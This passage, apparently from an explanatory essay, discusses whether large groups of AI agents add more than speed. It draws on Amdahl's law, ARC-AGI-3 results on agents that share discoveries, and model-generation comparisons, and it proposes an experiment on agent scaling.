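Speed alone could matter a great deal at this scale. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years. If a job that size can be split up, the group could finish in four days what is out of reach in practice for one agent, even if no member is any cleverer. But by Amdahl's law, if even 1% of the work had to happen in order, the group would need at least a year.

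The ARC-AGI-3 experiments are better evidence that extra agents add more than speed, because one agent with five times the moves did far worse than five that shared their discoveries. Park and colleagues also found that the advantage grew with team size. Three agents that shared discoveries did as well as 13 working separately, and five did as well as 33. But they warn that returns may diminish beyond five. Results from two small teams are also too little evidence to predict how a million agents would perform.

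A better model can also achieve much more than a few extra copies of an old one. On the official ARC-AGI-3 score, which also rewards winning in few moves, the best agent in each team of five Sonnet agents averaged 13.6%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra, a newer model. The two tests used different games and software, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, wrote in his introduction that he wasn't sure how much the limits of large groups matter while models are improving so steadily.

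Naam's argument also applies mainly to hard problems that many agents work on together. It matters little for a company with 10,000 unrelated audits, which could use 10,000 copies even if they never communicated. A laboratory could test how much adding agents helps on the hardest problems by running one model on the same unsolved problem with 10, 100 and 10,000 agents, keeping total compute the same.
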